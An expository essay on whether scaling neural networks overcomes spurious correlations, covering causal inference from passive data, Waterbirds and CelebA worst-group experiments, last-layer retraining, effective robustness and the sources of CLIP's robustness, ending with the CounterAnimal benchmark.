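The obvious weakness of the ice cream example is that it assumes nothing in the data distinguishes the towns. Deep networks can internally estimate things that nobody recorded. One defender of scaling compares this to Mendel, who inferred that peas carry hereditary factors long before anyone had observed a gene. The critics answer that Mendel could test his inference because he bred the plants himself. They say a network restricted to recorded data can guess at hidden factors but can never determine which guess is right.

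The critics' answer requires more certainty than prediction does. A network doesn't have to be certain which town a picture shows, because a good guess already lowers the loss. Suppose that, averaged over all weather, half the people in the sunnier town wear shorts and a fifth of those in the cloudy one do. The model is given a picture of someone in shorts, along with ten earlier pictures from the same camera, taken on different days, five of which also show someone in shorts. The odds that this is the sunnier town are then about nine to one, and the best prediction rises from 64 to 80 per cent. Telling the towns apart perfectly would reduce the loss by about 0.12 bits for each shorts-wearer, roughly eleven times the reduction from replacing a cue that is right 99.9 per cent of the time with a perfect rule.

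Gupta and colleagues developed this idea into a training method that uses unlabelled examples from the new environment in place of a label for that environment. They report theory and experiments in which this context let the model "zoom-in" on the predictor best suited to the environment, with significant gains on unfamiliar data. The method depends on the developer keeping data from each environment together. If she shuffles pictures from both towns into one stream, the earlier pictures no longer indicate which town the present one came from. Ordinary text is less prone to this problem, since a web page usually reaches the network in one piece. The critics' statement that ERM can never learn a sound model without labels for its sources is therefore too strong as a claim about prediction.

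The argument is closer to the truth about actions than about predictions. When the model is told it is in the sunnier town, it correctly predicts that 83.5 per cent of shorts-wearers will buy ice cream, but it is as likely as before to recommend free shorts because it still has no data on the sun.

Sometimes the context reveals the weather as well as the town. If five other people walk past in the same minute, all wearing shorts, the sun is almost certainly out. The model should then predict 90 per cent for the next person whatever she is wearing, so there is no longer any reason to offer her shorts. A network that can estimate the hidden cause from moment to moment gets both the forecast and the advice right. Ortega and colleagues describe this favourable situation, in which conditioning on an action and intervening give the same answer. But it can break down as soon as the system acts.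 If the system has just handed shorts to five people and then treats their shorts as evidence of sun, it makes the same mistake as the imitator at the slot machine.

### Learning about causes from text

Another defence is that language models do not have to work out causes from patterns of clothing, because people have already written the causes down. The training text contains specific facts (the moon causes the tides) and general lessons about correlation and causation. Most educated people also learned their science from books and have never run a controlled trial. A model with this knowledge could predict what would happen if the seller gave away shorts. It might even predict how a model like itself would go wrong when it started to act.

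The critics accept that models will learn to talk about causality as people do. They are more doubtful that a model will apply this knowledge reliably, or use it internally when nobody has asked about causes.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, give the best theoretical support for the defence. They point out that the data a model receives passively can include the results of interventions, such as the experiments reported in a scientific paper. A model may learn from such records how to experiment, even if it learns nothing about the particular system it will face. Their formal argument considers an expert who first sets each variable in turn and watches the others, and then uses what he has found to reach a goal. The first stage is a fixed routine that is easy to imitate. A model that carries it out on a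 new system will uncover the causal structure, and could then in principle use it to reach a goal.

The researchers then tested whether a network would learn the strategy in practice. They trained one to imitate an expert on systems of five variables, A to E, whose connections changed in every episode. In training, D never had any influence on E. In the tests, E depended most strongly on D or on a chain passing through D, and the network had to discover this by experiment and then make E as large as possible. It earned close to the best possible reward, and its choices matched the expert's strategy better than they matched rules based on correlation. A follow-up confirmed that the network had to intervene during the test, because observing alone was not enough.

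In another of their experiments, the rewarded object always differed from the others in colour, shape and texture at once during training, so the rewards did not indicate which feature mattered. Some networks also learned to predict a short explanation that mentioned only the shape. When the three features later pointed to different objects, these networks mostly chose the one with the unusual shape. The explanations had substituted for training examples that separate the features. Networks trained on explanations about texture followed texture instead, so the method depends on the quality of the explanations, and the internet contains many confident mistakes about causes.

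Lampinen and colleagues found something similar in a large language model. They gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and no post-training, four worked examples of experiments in which a feature such as colour or shape turned out to matter. It could then handle a case in which texture mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. These results are encouraging, but there were few variables, the possible experiments were simple, and the data showed an expert who was already experimenting. Lampinen and colleagues expect active training to produce more robust strategies, and they warn against concluding that confounding is no longer a problem for passive learners.

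There is also some evidence on the narrower question of when models absorb the text they are trained on. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) trained language models on definitions from two sources, one reliable and one unreliable, each marked with its own tag. When the models were later trained on new definitions, they learned those with the reliable tag much more readily, although nobody had programmed them to. This is somewhat reassuring about the confident mistakes, but remembering a definition is much easier than letting a stated fact about causes override a cue that has worked many times in training.

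### Keeping both patterns

Perhaps the model could learn both that wearing shorts predicts buying ice cream and that it does not cause it, and use whichever fact is relevant, as a sensible person does. A model that ignored the correlation would forecast worse, since without information about the weather it would have to give everyone in the sunnier town the same 57.5 per cent chance of buying ice cream. Text gives a model practice at both types of question, because people write about what shorts-wearers tend to buy and about what happened when a shop tried a promotion. To predict either type of passage well, the model has to tell them apart.

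When a causal pattern and a spurious one predict equally well, ERM does not determine which the model will use. *CausalNTP* (2026) changes the training objective to favor the causal one. The model makes a prediction from text arranged so that causes come before effects, then learns to reproduce that prediction when the same facts arrive in another order. In theory, the smallest network that achieves this predicts each item from its direct causes alone, and experiments on artificial data supported this. The paper shows that a training objective can favor causes, but it has not tested how the method scales in natural language and does not show that ordinary large models fail to favor causes.

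Richens and Everitt ask what a system must have learned if it copes well with change. They measure its performance by regret, the amount by which its expected reward falls short of the best possible. Suppose an outsider can see which decisions a system would make after any local change to any variable in its environment, and the system's regret is always small. Then, for almost all environments, the outsider can reconstruct an approximate causal model from those decisions alone. When regret is small, the model's errors shrink in proportion to it, and at zero regret the model is exact. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions under such changes. In their example, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment. To keep judging risks well without retraining, she has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce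 the symptoms.

Both sides can use this theorem. Advocates can say that training across many varied environments rewards causal knowledge, because no system can do well in all of them without it. Richens and Everitt say this too, and suggest it could help explain how broad competence arises from a narrow objective. But they add that the incentive is useless if the training data are compatible with several causal models. The data in the table above are like this, so a system rewarded for knowing whether shorts cause ice cream sales still could not learn the answer from them.

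The theorem's conditions are also demanding. The system has to cope with changes to every variable, so good performance after a few familiar changes guarantees only that it has learned part of the causal model. The proofs also cover only decisions that do not alter the environment, such as forecasts and diagnoses. They do not cover giving away shorts to sell ice cream, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such decisions. *General agents contain world models* (2025), which studies goal-directed systems, reports that a system that pursues only immediate reward can be optimal without learning how its actions change the world, so a high score on one-step tasks is weak evidence of causal knowledge.

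Some networks trained purely on prediction seem to acquire something like a causal model. Richens and Everitt cite a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and formed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for positions that could not have arisen in training. Othello is a favourable case, however, because the list of moves completely determines the board, leaving no hidden common cause to produce a spurious correlation.

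### Repair by further training

The last reply is that developers can correct whatever pretraining leaves wrong. How well this works depends on the data they use. If they collect more recordings in the cloudy town and continue with ERM, the network will move from 64 per cent towards 44.5. It will forecast well there until the climate or the fashion changes, but it will still rely on shorts to predict ice cream sales. The critics object that fine-tuning on new recordings mainly replaces old spurious correlations with new ones. Fine-tuning may be more effective where the network has already learned the reliable feature but gives it too little weight. Some researchers argue that retraining the last layer is then enough.

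Online training could correct the belief about shorts with a very small experiment. The apparent effect in the recordings is 52 percentage points. If the seller chose forty people at random and gave shorts to twenty of them, chance alone would rarely produce a gap even half that size, so the result would quickly reveal the mistake. Pretraining could reduce the evidence needed further, since a model already trained on text about weather and appetite might need very little.

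The critics concede that training on actions in the real setting would be better, but they leave open whether it would be enough. Their argument was about models trained mostly on fixed recordings, with a little fine-tuning at the end. With the growth of reinforcement learning, the premise about fixed data now describes only part of how developers train a model, but the other premises are unaffected. Reinforcement learning tests only the causal beliefs that matter for reward in its training tasks. Shorts are cheap to give away, but a system that advises on surgery or interest rates cannot experiment so freely. Someone also has to collect the evidence again for each new cue, unless the model has learned how to look for causes in general, as the networks of Lampinen and colleagues did on a small scale.

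## Experiments that plant a spurious correlation and vary the size of the model

Theory cannot settle what a network will do when the reliable feature is clearly visible in the data but the shortcut is easier to learn. Researchers can test this directly by building a data set with a misleading cue, choosing how often the cue fails, and training networks of different sizes on it.

### Birds on the wrong background

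The best-known data set of this type is Waterbirds. Its makers cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of forest or open water. The network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and in training 95 per cent of the birds appear against the background that suits them. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, give the number of training images in each group:

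| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A network that recognised every background and ignored the birds would get 240 of the 4,795 images wrong, an average error of 5 per cent. Its worst-group error would be 100 per cent, because it would misclassify every waterbird in a forest. The test images show each type of bird equally often on both backgrounds, which gives experimenters enough rare cases to measure the error on them. When experimenters report an average error, they usually weight each group by its share of the training data.

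Other benchmarks follow the same plan. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the network has to recognise blond hair. The misleading cue is the person's sex, since only about 1 per cent of the pictures show blond men. In MultiNLI the network has to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and the misleading cue for a contradiction is a word such as "never". In CivilComments it has to spot toxic comments, and the misleading cue is a mention of a group such as women or Muslims.

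Every Waterbirds image shows the bird, so the network can learn a reliable rule, and the 240 counterexamples push ERM toward learning it. Removing those 240 images creates the harder case, where the cue never fails in training. But the design cannot test a hidden common cause, because the picture contains everything the network needs. The results below therefore have little bearing on the critics' ice cream example.

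### Larger networks and rare groups

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, studied how worst-group error changes as a model grows past the size at which it makes no mistakes on its training data. For CelebA they trained a ten-layer image network and varied its width from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds they passed each image through a fixed, pretrained network and trained only a simple classifier on random combinations of its outputs. They varied the model's size by changing the number of combinations from 1 to 10,000.

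In their main experiments, they upweighted the rare groups by dividing each image's loss by its group's share of the training data, rather than using plain ERM. On Waterbirds, a mistake on a waterbird in a forest therefore counts about 62 times as much as a mistake on a landbird in a forest.

With upweighting, larger models had a lower average error but a higher worst-group error. The best Waterbirds model used only 90 combinations and got 26.6 per cent of the worst group wrong. Models large enough to fit the training data perfectly got at least 42.4 per cent wrong. CelebA showed a wider gap:

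| Training on CelebA | Network | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ERM, all data | Largest | 4.6% | over 50% |
| Rare groups upweighted | Smallest | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| Rare groups upweighted | Large | lower than 11.3% | over 60% |
| Equal groups, most data discarded | Large | 11.1% | 15.1% |

Larger models had higher worst-group error only when the researchers upweighted the rare groups. With plain empirical risk minimisation (ERM), worst-group error was over 50 per cent on CelebA and about 44 per cent on Waterbirds at every size, close to the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. Average error fell with size, to 4.2 per cent at best on Waterbirds, but a model that identified backgrounds perfectly and ignored the birds would have an average error of 5 per cent.

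The ERM result is more relevant to the dispute about scale, because pretraining does not upweight groups that nobody has identified. It does not fully support either side. Larger models showed no greater dependence on the cue in worst-group performance, but they also did no better where the cue failed, even though their average performance steadily improved.

### Why memorising the exceptions can be cheaper

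A model can fit its training data perfectly by using the background and memorising the birds that appear on the wrong background, or by using the bird itself and memorising the pictures in which it is hard to identify. Sagawa and colleagues propose that training leads large models to whichever solution needs less memorising. Small models cannot memorise much, so with upweighting they can avoid large losses only by learning to recognise the birds.

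They tested the idea on simulated data. Each of 3,000 examples had 100 very noisy measurements of the real feature and 100 much cleaner measurements of the misleading one, which agreed with the label 90 per cent of the time. Averaging the measurements of the real feature still gives the wrong answer for about 16 per cent of examples. A crude count of the examples that each rule leaves to be memorised shows why the shortcut wins, and what would change that:

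| Training data | Left over by the shortcut | Left over by the real feature |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 examples, 10% counterexamples | 300 | about 480 |
| 6,000 examples, 10% counterexamples | 600 | about 950 |
| 600 examples, 50% counterexamples | 300 | about 95 |

Doubling the data without changing the mix doubles both numbers, so the shortcut still has the lower one. Changing the balance reverses which number is lower, even though it removes most of the data. In the simulations, larger models did better on the worst group when the groups were equal in size or when the researchers made the misleading measurements noisy enough.

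The theoretical version concerns a linear model with many extra noise inputs that it can use to memorise individual examples. When such a model has room to fit everything, training settles on the solution with the smallest weights. For large models, Sagawa and colleagues proved bounds of the form

$$\|w_{\text{shortcut}}\|^2 \le a + b\,n_{\text{counter}}, \qquad \|w_{\text{real}}\|^2 \ge c\,n$$

where the first w is a solution that uses the shortcut and the second is any that uses the real feature instead, n is the number of training examples, n_counter the number of counterexamples, and a, b and c are constants. If counterexamples are rare enough, the shortcut has the smaller weights. Under one set of conditions, with at most one counterexample in 2,001 and a very clean cue, a sufficiently large model gets at least two-thirds of the worst group wrong. A small upweighted model, under comparable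 conditions, gets less than a quarter wrong.

The same analysis explains why upweighting stops working. Once a model has memorised a picture of a waterbird in a forest, its loss on that picture is close to zero and stays close to zero even when multiplied by 62. In the linear model, training produces exactly the same classifier with or without the weights.

Discarding data works because it changes what the model has to memorise. The researchers discarded images at random until all four groups were the size of the smallest, which left 3.4 per cent of CelebA and 4.6 per cent of Waterbirds. Increasing model size then lowered both average and worst-group error. On CelebA, the large network's worst-group error fell to 15.1 per cent, ten percentage points below the best result with upweighting.

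The experiment changed both the quantity of data and its balance, and the theory attributes the benefit to balance, so the result does not show that more data is harmful. Adding more data of the same mix might even help a model of fixed size, since the model would eventually have too many examples to memorise and upweighting would work again. In this account, the effect depends on the model's size relative to the amount of data.

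Sagawa and colleagues note that models learn their simulated shortcut because it is less noisy than the real feature, whereas models may learn shortcuts in real data because they are simpler. They also found that a strong penalty on large weights, which prevents perfect memorisation, lowered worst-group error in large upweighted models but somewhat raised average error. On Waterbirds, larger models seemed to do better with that penalty than smaller ones.

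### Pretrained models, and data seen once

It would be a mistake to apply the memorisation account directly to the pretraining of language models.

Sagawa's large models trained repeatedly on the same images until they classified all of them correctly, whereas a large language model is rarely trained on the same text twice and so gains little by memorising exceptions. A network that relies on the shortcut incurs the full loss on each new counterexample, so the training signal to learn the real feature doesn't vanish as it does for a model with no training error left.

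The account fits fine-tuning better, because developers often train a large model repeatedly on a small, specialised data set. Several groups have studied this situation, and their results are more encouraging for scale. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) trained image and language networks of many sizes with plain ERM. Larger pretrained networks had lower worst-group error on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, but size made no clear difference on CelebA. Going from an 18-layer network to a 152-layer one of the same family cut the error on Waterbirds by about 18 per cent. Networks that started from random parameters got neither better nor worse with size on any of the data sets.

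So size helped only when the network had already learned from other data. That fits the advocates' case for breadth, since a larger network can bring more of what it learned elsewhere to a new task. It gives less support to the idea that size alone makes a network better at rejecting a cue.

*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) found that larger pretrained models generally had lower worst-group error, but only with suitable class balancing. Class balancing means training on equal numbers of landbirds and waterbirds, whatever the background, so a developer can do it without knowing what the misleading cue is. Discarding surplus images from the larger class helped on CelebA but hurt on Waterbirds, where it cut the number of landbirds over water from 184 to about 56. Repeating or upweighting examples from the smaller class worked at first on CelebA and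 CivilComments, but worst-group accuracy collapsed later in training. The researchers suspect that the networks were overfitting the few rare examples they saw repeatedly, which would fit the memorisation account.

Pham and LaBonte do not quite agree on whether larger pretrained models improve without balancing. They used different networks and training lengths, and either could explain the disagreement.

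*AGRO*, a 2022 paper on finding groups where models fail, compared pretrained models on MultiNLI and reports that greater size and better pretraining reduced both average and worst-group error but left the gap between them unchanged. This suggests that the larger models were better at the task overall but no less affected by the spurious cue. Users who meet many of the rare cases still benefit, but the lower worst-group error is not evidence of effective robustness.

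*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) planted various kinds of material in the pretraining text of language models and found that its effects generally grew with model size, between 179 million and 2.7 billion parameters. The material was not designed as a shortcut, but the result suggests that larger models also learn more of what developers don't want them to learn. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) found that models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had all learned accidental correlations from post-training data.

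### Features that a network has but does not use

A network that misclassifies birds because of the background may still be able to recognise them. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a 50-layer network, pretrained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, on their own versions of Waterbirds. With the usual 95 per cent match between bird and background, worst-group error was 26.2 per cent. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey at test time, the error fell to 6.3 per cent, almost as low as for a network trained without the misleading backgrounds.

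This suggested a repair that needs little computation. The last layer of such a network computes a weighted sum of the features extracted by the earlier layers. The researchers kept those layers fixed and fitted a new last layer on a small data set with groups of equal size, where the background was no longer informative.

| Data set | Worst-group error, before | after | Average error, before | after |
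|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 25.1% | 7.1% | 1.9% | 5.8% |
| CelebA | 53.1% | 11.7% | 4.7% | 8.7% |
| MultiNLI | 34.1% | 25.3% | 17.2% | 17.9% |
| CivilComments | 44.4% | 29.9% | 7.9% | 12.8% |

The rise in average error helps to explain why ERM leaves the shortcut in place. A perfect bird classifier would not need the background, but an imperfect one makes fewer mistakes on typical pictures if it also uses the water in the background. The compression argument compares the shortcut with a perfect rule, but real networks combine imperfect rules, so a misleading cue can still reduce their average error.

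Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, then asked whether special training methods learn better features or only weight the features better. On Waterbirds, plain ERM had a worst-group error of 31.2 per cent, against 9.4 per cent for a method that directly minimises the loss of the worst group. After the researchers refitted the last layer of both networks, the errors were 8.9 and 10 per cent respectively, so the special method's advantage had come mainly from how it weighted the features.

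They also compared 78 networks on Waterbirds. Those with better average accuracy generally had better features for recognising birds, as measured by refitting the last layer. This supports the idea that scaling helps networks learn the right features. Before the refit, however, many networks had a worst-group accuracy of around 20 per cent, and worst-group accuracy had little relation to average accuracy.

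Waterbirds is a weak test of large pretrained networks. One network, pretrained on a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 categories, reached a worst-group error of 6 per cent when only a new last layer was trained on Waterbirds. Its pretraining categories already included many of the birds, so Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as a main measure of feature learning. A low error may mean only that the network learned to recognise the birds during pretraining. That helps the user, but it is weak evidence of how the network would handle a cue in an unfamiliar subject.

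Medical images are harder for last-layer retraining. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that it could improve performance on the worst group in realistic medical data but left the networks susceptible to spurious correlations. *Freeze then Train* (2022) gives a theoretical reason why the method can fail. ERM learns the real features well only if they are much less noisy than the misleading ones. Otherwise, training can leave the network with worse features than it had after pretraining.

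Kirichenko and colleagues found that replacing only the last layer had a limited effect when they tried to make a network classify objects by shape instead of surface texture. The original network chose by shape in 21.4 per cent of cases where the two conflicted. Training a new last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34 per cent, while training the whole network on such pictures gave 81.4 per cent.

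Last-layer retraining requires somebody to identify the cue and collect examples in which it fails, so even where the method works, scale is not what removes the shortcut. But the method does show that the remaining correction can be small once a network has good features, which makes "no change except more scale" a poor description of what developers would have to give up.

### Learning order and learning rates

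Simplicity bias is a network's tendency to rely on simple features even when more complex ones predict as well or better. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, tracked this bias as a network trained on coloured digits. The network learned the colour very early, and the shape of the digit became dominant only later. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves, in a simple mathematical setting, that training prioritises a shortcut feature.

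Gwern's argument predicts this order, but the later stage is not guaranteed. When Li and colleagues added random noise to the images, reliance on colour increased, although the noise contained no information about the label. Computing each correction from a smaller batch of examples reduced that reliance. Their theory likewise links training on the whole data set at once to the shortcut and training on small random batches to the real feature. It assumes that separate parts of the network already handle the two features, which may not be true of large models.

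The networks in *Complexity Matters* (2024) had an unlimited supply of fresh data, which is closer to the conditions of pretraining. A simple misleading feature still considerably slowed learning of the real one, sometimes even when the two were about equally complex. The networks learned both at the same time, and they retained the misleading feature internally even after learning the real one well from the fresh data. A retained feature doesn't necessarily affect the answer, but it remains available to any later training that rewards its use.

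The learning rate, which sets the size of each correction to the parameters, also affects how much a network relies on a spurious cue. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks of several designs and sizes on data in which 2.5 to 10 per cent of the examples were counterexamples. Larger learning rates consistently made the networks more accurate on tests where the cue was no longer informative. The researchers attribute the effect to confident mistakes on the counterexamples. These mistakes have a high loss, which presumably gives the rare examples more influence on what the network learns next.

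If so, the learning rate changes how well a network uses its counterexamples, and should have no effect where there are none. It also complicates comparisons between model sizes. Pham and colleagues kept the training settings the same within each series of networks, which is a reasonable way to isolate size. But a learning rate that suits a small network may be too low or too high for a large one, so a different choice could change the apparent effect of size on the worst group.

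### When the background always matches

Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a network on a version of Waterbirds with no counterexamples. Its worst-group error rose to 61.6 per cent, but was only 6 per cent on plain grey backgrounds, so the network could still recognise birds when the background gave no cue. It had been pretrained on ImageNet, and much of that ability probably came from photographs outside the experiment.

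To test a network without such help, they trained another one from scratch on pictures with two halves. The top half showed a 0 or a 1, which are easy to tell apart, and the bottom half showed something harder. When the halves always agreed in training, the network followed the digit every time they disagreed in the test, so its worst-group error was 100 per cent. A new last layer could still recover much of the right answer from the network's features if the bottom half showed a coat or a dress, but much less if it showed a car or a truck. When just 1 per cent of the training pictures were counterexamples, the network learned good features for all the versions.

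The difference between 99 and 100 per cent is therefore larger than it looks. A few counterexamples can be enough to make a network learn the real feature, even if they are too few to make it rely on that feature. Without counterexamples, whether the network learns the real feature depends on what it had already learned and on how much harder that feature is to learn than the spurious one.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tried to reduce a model's reliance on a background that perfectly predicted the label by changing the training objective. They used DINOv2, a pretrained image network, and 2,066 training images of birds, all on matching backgrounds. Plain empirical risk minimization (ERM), which minimizes average training loss, gave a worst-group error of 48.4 per cent.

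For their correction, which they call reliance shaping, they placed 64 other birds on both backgrounds and recorded the network's internal activity for the resulting 128 pictures. Subtracting the average activity for land from the average for water gives a direction, v, along which the activity changes when only the background does. They then trained the network to minimise

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nu(z,v)^2\big]$$

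where the first term is the usual loss, z is the internal activity for a picture, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and ν measures how much the network's answer depends on movement along v. In the simplest version, ν is the slope of the output in that direction, so the penalty is zero if a slight change in the background leaves the answer alone.

Worst-group error fell to between 2.3 and 7 per cent, depending on how the researchers measured the direction v. When they held v fixed, the network came to represent the background along a different direction, where the penalty did not apply. Recalculating v every 100 training steps solved this problem.

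The 128 extra pictures had no labels for the type of bird, but they provided information that the training labels could not, because they showed which part of the picture was background. The researchers still had to know that the background was the problem. Adding more pictures of birds on matching backgrounds would not have helped. A larger network might have favoured the birds because of its pretraining, but the experiment did not vary network size on this task.

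## Image models tested on photographs unlike their training data

Most released image models learned from photographs without deliberately planted cues. Researchers can test these models on photographs that differ from the training data in less controlled ways than in planted-cue experiments. Much of this work uses ImageNet, whose standard training set has 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories.

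### Accuracy on the line

Researchers usually test each model on held-out photographs from the same source as the training data and on a shifted set with matching categories. ImageNetV2 is a shifted set that follows ImageNet's original collection procedure as closely as possible. People do about equally well on the original and new photographs, but most ImageNet models score about 12 percentage points lower on the new ones. Other shifted sets contain sketches, artworks, or objects photographed at odd angles against random backgrounds.

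In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues plotted thousands of models' accuracy on unfamiliar images against their accuracy on images like their training data. The points often fell almost exactly on a line. For 219 models tested on ImageNetV2, the line accounted for 99.6 per cent of the variation in accuracy on the unfamiliar images. The fit was nearly as close for satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size, training it for longer or giving it more data from the same source moved it along the line but not off it. Scale therefore improved accuracy on unfamiliar images only as much as the improvement on familiar ones would predict.

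Miller and colleagues offer a candidate explanation based on a simplified model in which the data for each category form a bell-shaped cloud. In the simplest case there are two equally common categories, and a classifier separates them with a straight boundary. Its accuracy depends only on the distance from each cloud's centre to the boundary, divided by the cloud's spread in that direction. If a shift multiplies all these distances by α and all the spreads by γ, then

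$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}})$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which turns an accuracy into a number of standard deviations. With α/γ = 0.7, a classifier with 90 per cent accuracy falls to 82 per cent, and one with 80 per cent falls to 72. On graphs with probit axes, every classifier then lies on the same straight line.

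The linear pattern breaks if the shift adds noise in only some directions, because classifiers that rely on those directions lose more accuracy. A shift that reverses a misleading cue should have a similar effect, since it hurts only the models that use the cue. Models that scored 95 per cent on ordinary test data scored anywhere from about 50 to 95 per cent on tissue slides from an unfamiliar hospital. A linear pattern is therefore not evidence that models have no shortcuts, since they may all have much the same ones.

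### Measuring robustness separately from accuracy

Because of the line, a higher score on shifted data may only mean that a model is better at the task in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, dealt with this by subtracting the score that the line predicts:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big)$$

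Here β is the line fitted to standard models, and ρ is the effective robustness of model f. Suppose a model gets 75 per cent on ImageNet, and the line predicts 60 per cent on the shifted set. If the model gets 70 per cent there, its effective robustness is 70 − 60 = 10 points. A second model might get 85 per cent on ImageNet and 73 per cent on the shifted set, exactly as the line predicts. It has no effective robustness, but it is still the better choice for classifying the shifted photographs.

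Networks trained to resist deliberate tampering had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a set of difficult video frames, but for one common network design, this training lowered accuracy on those frames by an average of 8.5 points.

Taori and colleagues compared 204 ImageNet models and found that only training on more varied data improved effective robustness on several natural shifts. The gains were small. When the shift came from collecting the photographs differently, a network trained on 11,000 categories gained 2.1 points, and networks trained on a billion Instagram images gained about 1.5. Another network, trained on 300 million images, scored slightly below what its ImageNet accuracy predicted.

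### Where CLIP's robustness came from

In 2021, OpenAI's CLIP did much better. CLIP has an image network and a text network, trained together on 400 million captioned pictures. Training pushes the representation of each picture towards that of its caption and away from those of other captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a banana" and picks the closest match, so it needs no labelled ImageNet examples.

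Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) reported in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* that CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on differently distributed images by up to 75 per cent. On ImageNetV2, its accuracy fell by 6 percentage points instead of 12. They also looked for copies of test images in CLIP's training data and found that these rarely changed a score by more than 0.1 per cent.

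The researchers then fitted a new classifier to CLIP's image features, using ImageNet's labels. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points, to 85.4 per cent, but average accuracy on the shifted datasets fell slightly and most of the effective robustness disappeared. The researchers asked whether this gain came mainly from spurious correlations in ImageNet, but could not say with confidence. That explanation would fit the trade-off between typical and rare pictures that Kirichenko and colleagues saw when they retrained a model's last layer.

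CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, so its success did not show which differences mattered. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes: the number of training images, where the images came from, the captions, the phrases used in testing, and the training objective. Earlier experiments had ruled out the number of images, because training on random subsets lowered accuracy without changing effective robustness. Radford and colleagues had found that model size did not affect it either.

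Fang and colleagues tested whether training on captions explains CLIP's robustness. They recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then trained one network on the photographs and this text, using CLIP's method, and another on the same photographs with ordinary category labels. At a given accuracy on ImageNet, the two networks were about equally accurate on photographs unlike their training data, and both were much less accurate on them than OpenAI's CLIP.

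The researchers also tried to match CLIP's robustness using very little language. They first trained a network on 15 million Flickr photographs without their captions, then trained it to classify the 1.7 million whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet category, using that name as the label. The network scored 35.7 per cent on ImageNet and averaged 18.8 per cent across the shifted sets, compared with 37.9 and 19.9 for a CLIP model trained on the full captions. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's. Changing the test phrases had no comparable effect, nor did training on ImageNet pictures with objectives like CLIP's.

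Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its more diverse training images. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found that CLIP models were robust when trained on large web collections but not when trained on the captioned ImageNet pictures, which fits this conclusion. But ImageNet and Flickr differ in more than diversity, and the models in the controlled experiments were much less accurate than OpenAI's. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still described the cause as an open question.

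If Fang and colleagues are right, robustness improves when developers add new types of photographs rather than more of the same type. In practice, developers who want much more data have to collect it from more places, and captions let them do so without labelling anything by hand. An advocate of scaling can reasonably say that scaling usually involves adding new types of photographs.

Varied training data helps a model only with the kinds of images it includes. CLIP read printed text well but got only 88 per cent on the handwritten digits of MNIST, where a very simple classifier does better. The researchers found almost nothing like these digits in the training data. They wrote that CLIP "does little to address the underlying problem of brittle generalization", and called it naive to hope that a large enough data set would make every test familiar. They also warned that CLIP could still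 exploit any spurious correlation that its training data shared with the test. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found CLIP generally no more robust than standard models on shifts other than natural ones.

### CounterAnimal

Most of the shifted test sets on which CLIP looked robust had been designed around ImageNet models. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built one around CLIP in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. They collected 300 to 800 photographs of each of many animals from the wildlife site iNaturalist, removed unclear pictures and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then tested a small CLIP model on the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than 5 per cent between backgrounds. For each animal, they put photographs with the highest-accuracy background in an "easy" group and those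 with the lowest-accuracy background in a "hard" group. The resulting set, CounterAnimal, has 45 animals and about 13,000 photographs. The small CLIP model recognised 98 per cent of polar bears on snow but 71 per cent on grass, and 88 per cent of vultures in the sky but 42 per cent in trees.

Every other CLIP model they tested also did worse on the hard group. The table shows some of the results, with models trained on the same two billion web images (LAION-2B) in order of size:

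| CLIP model | Training pairs | Easy | Hard | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 |
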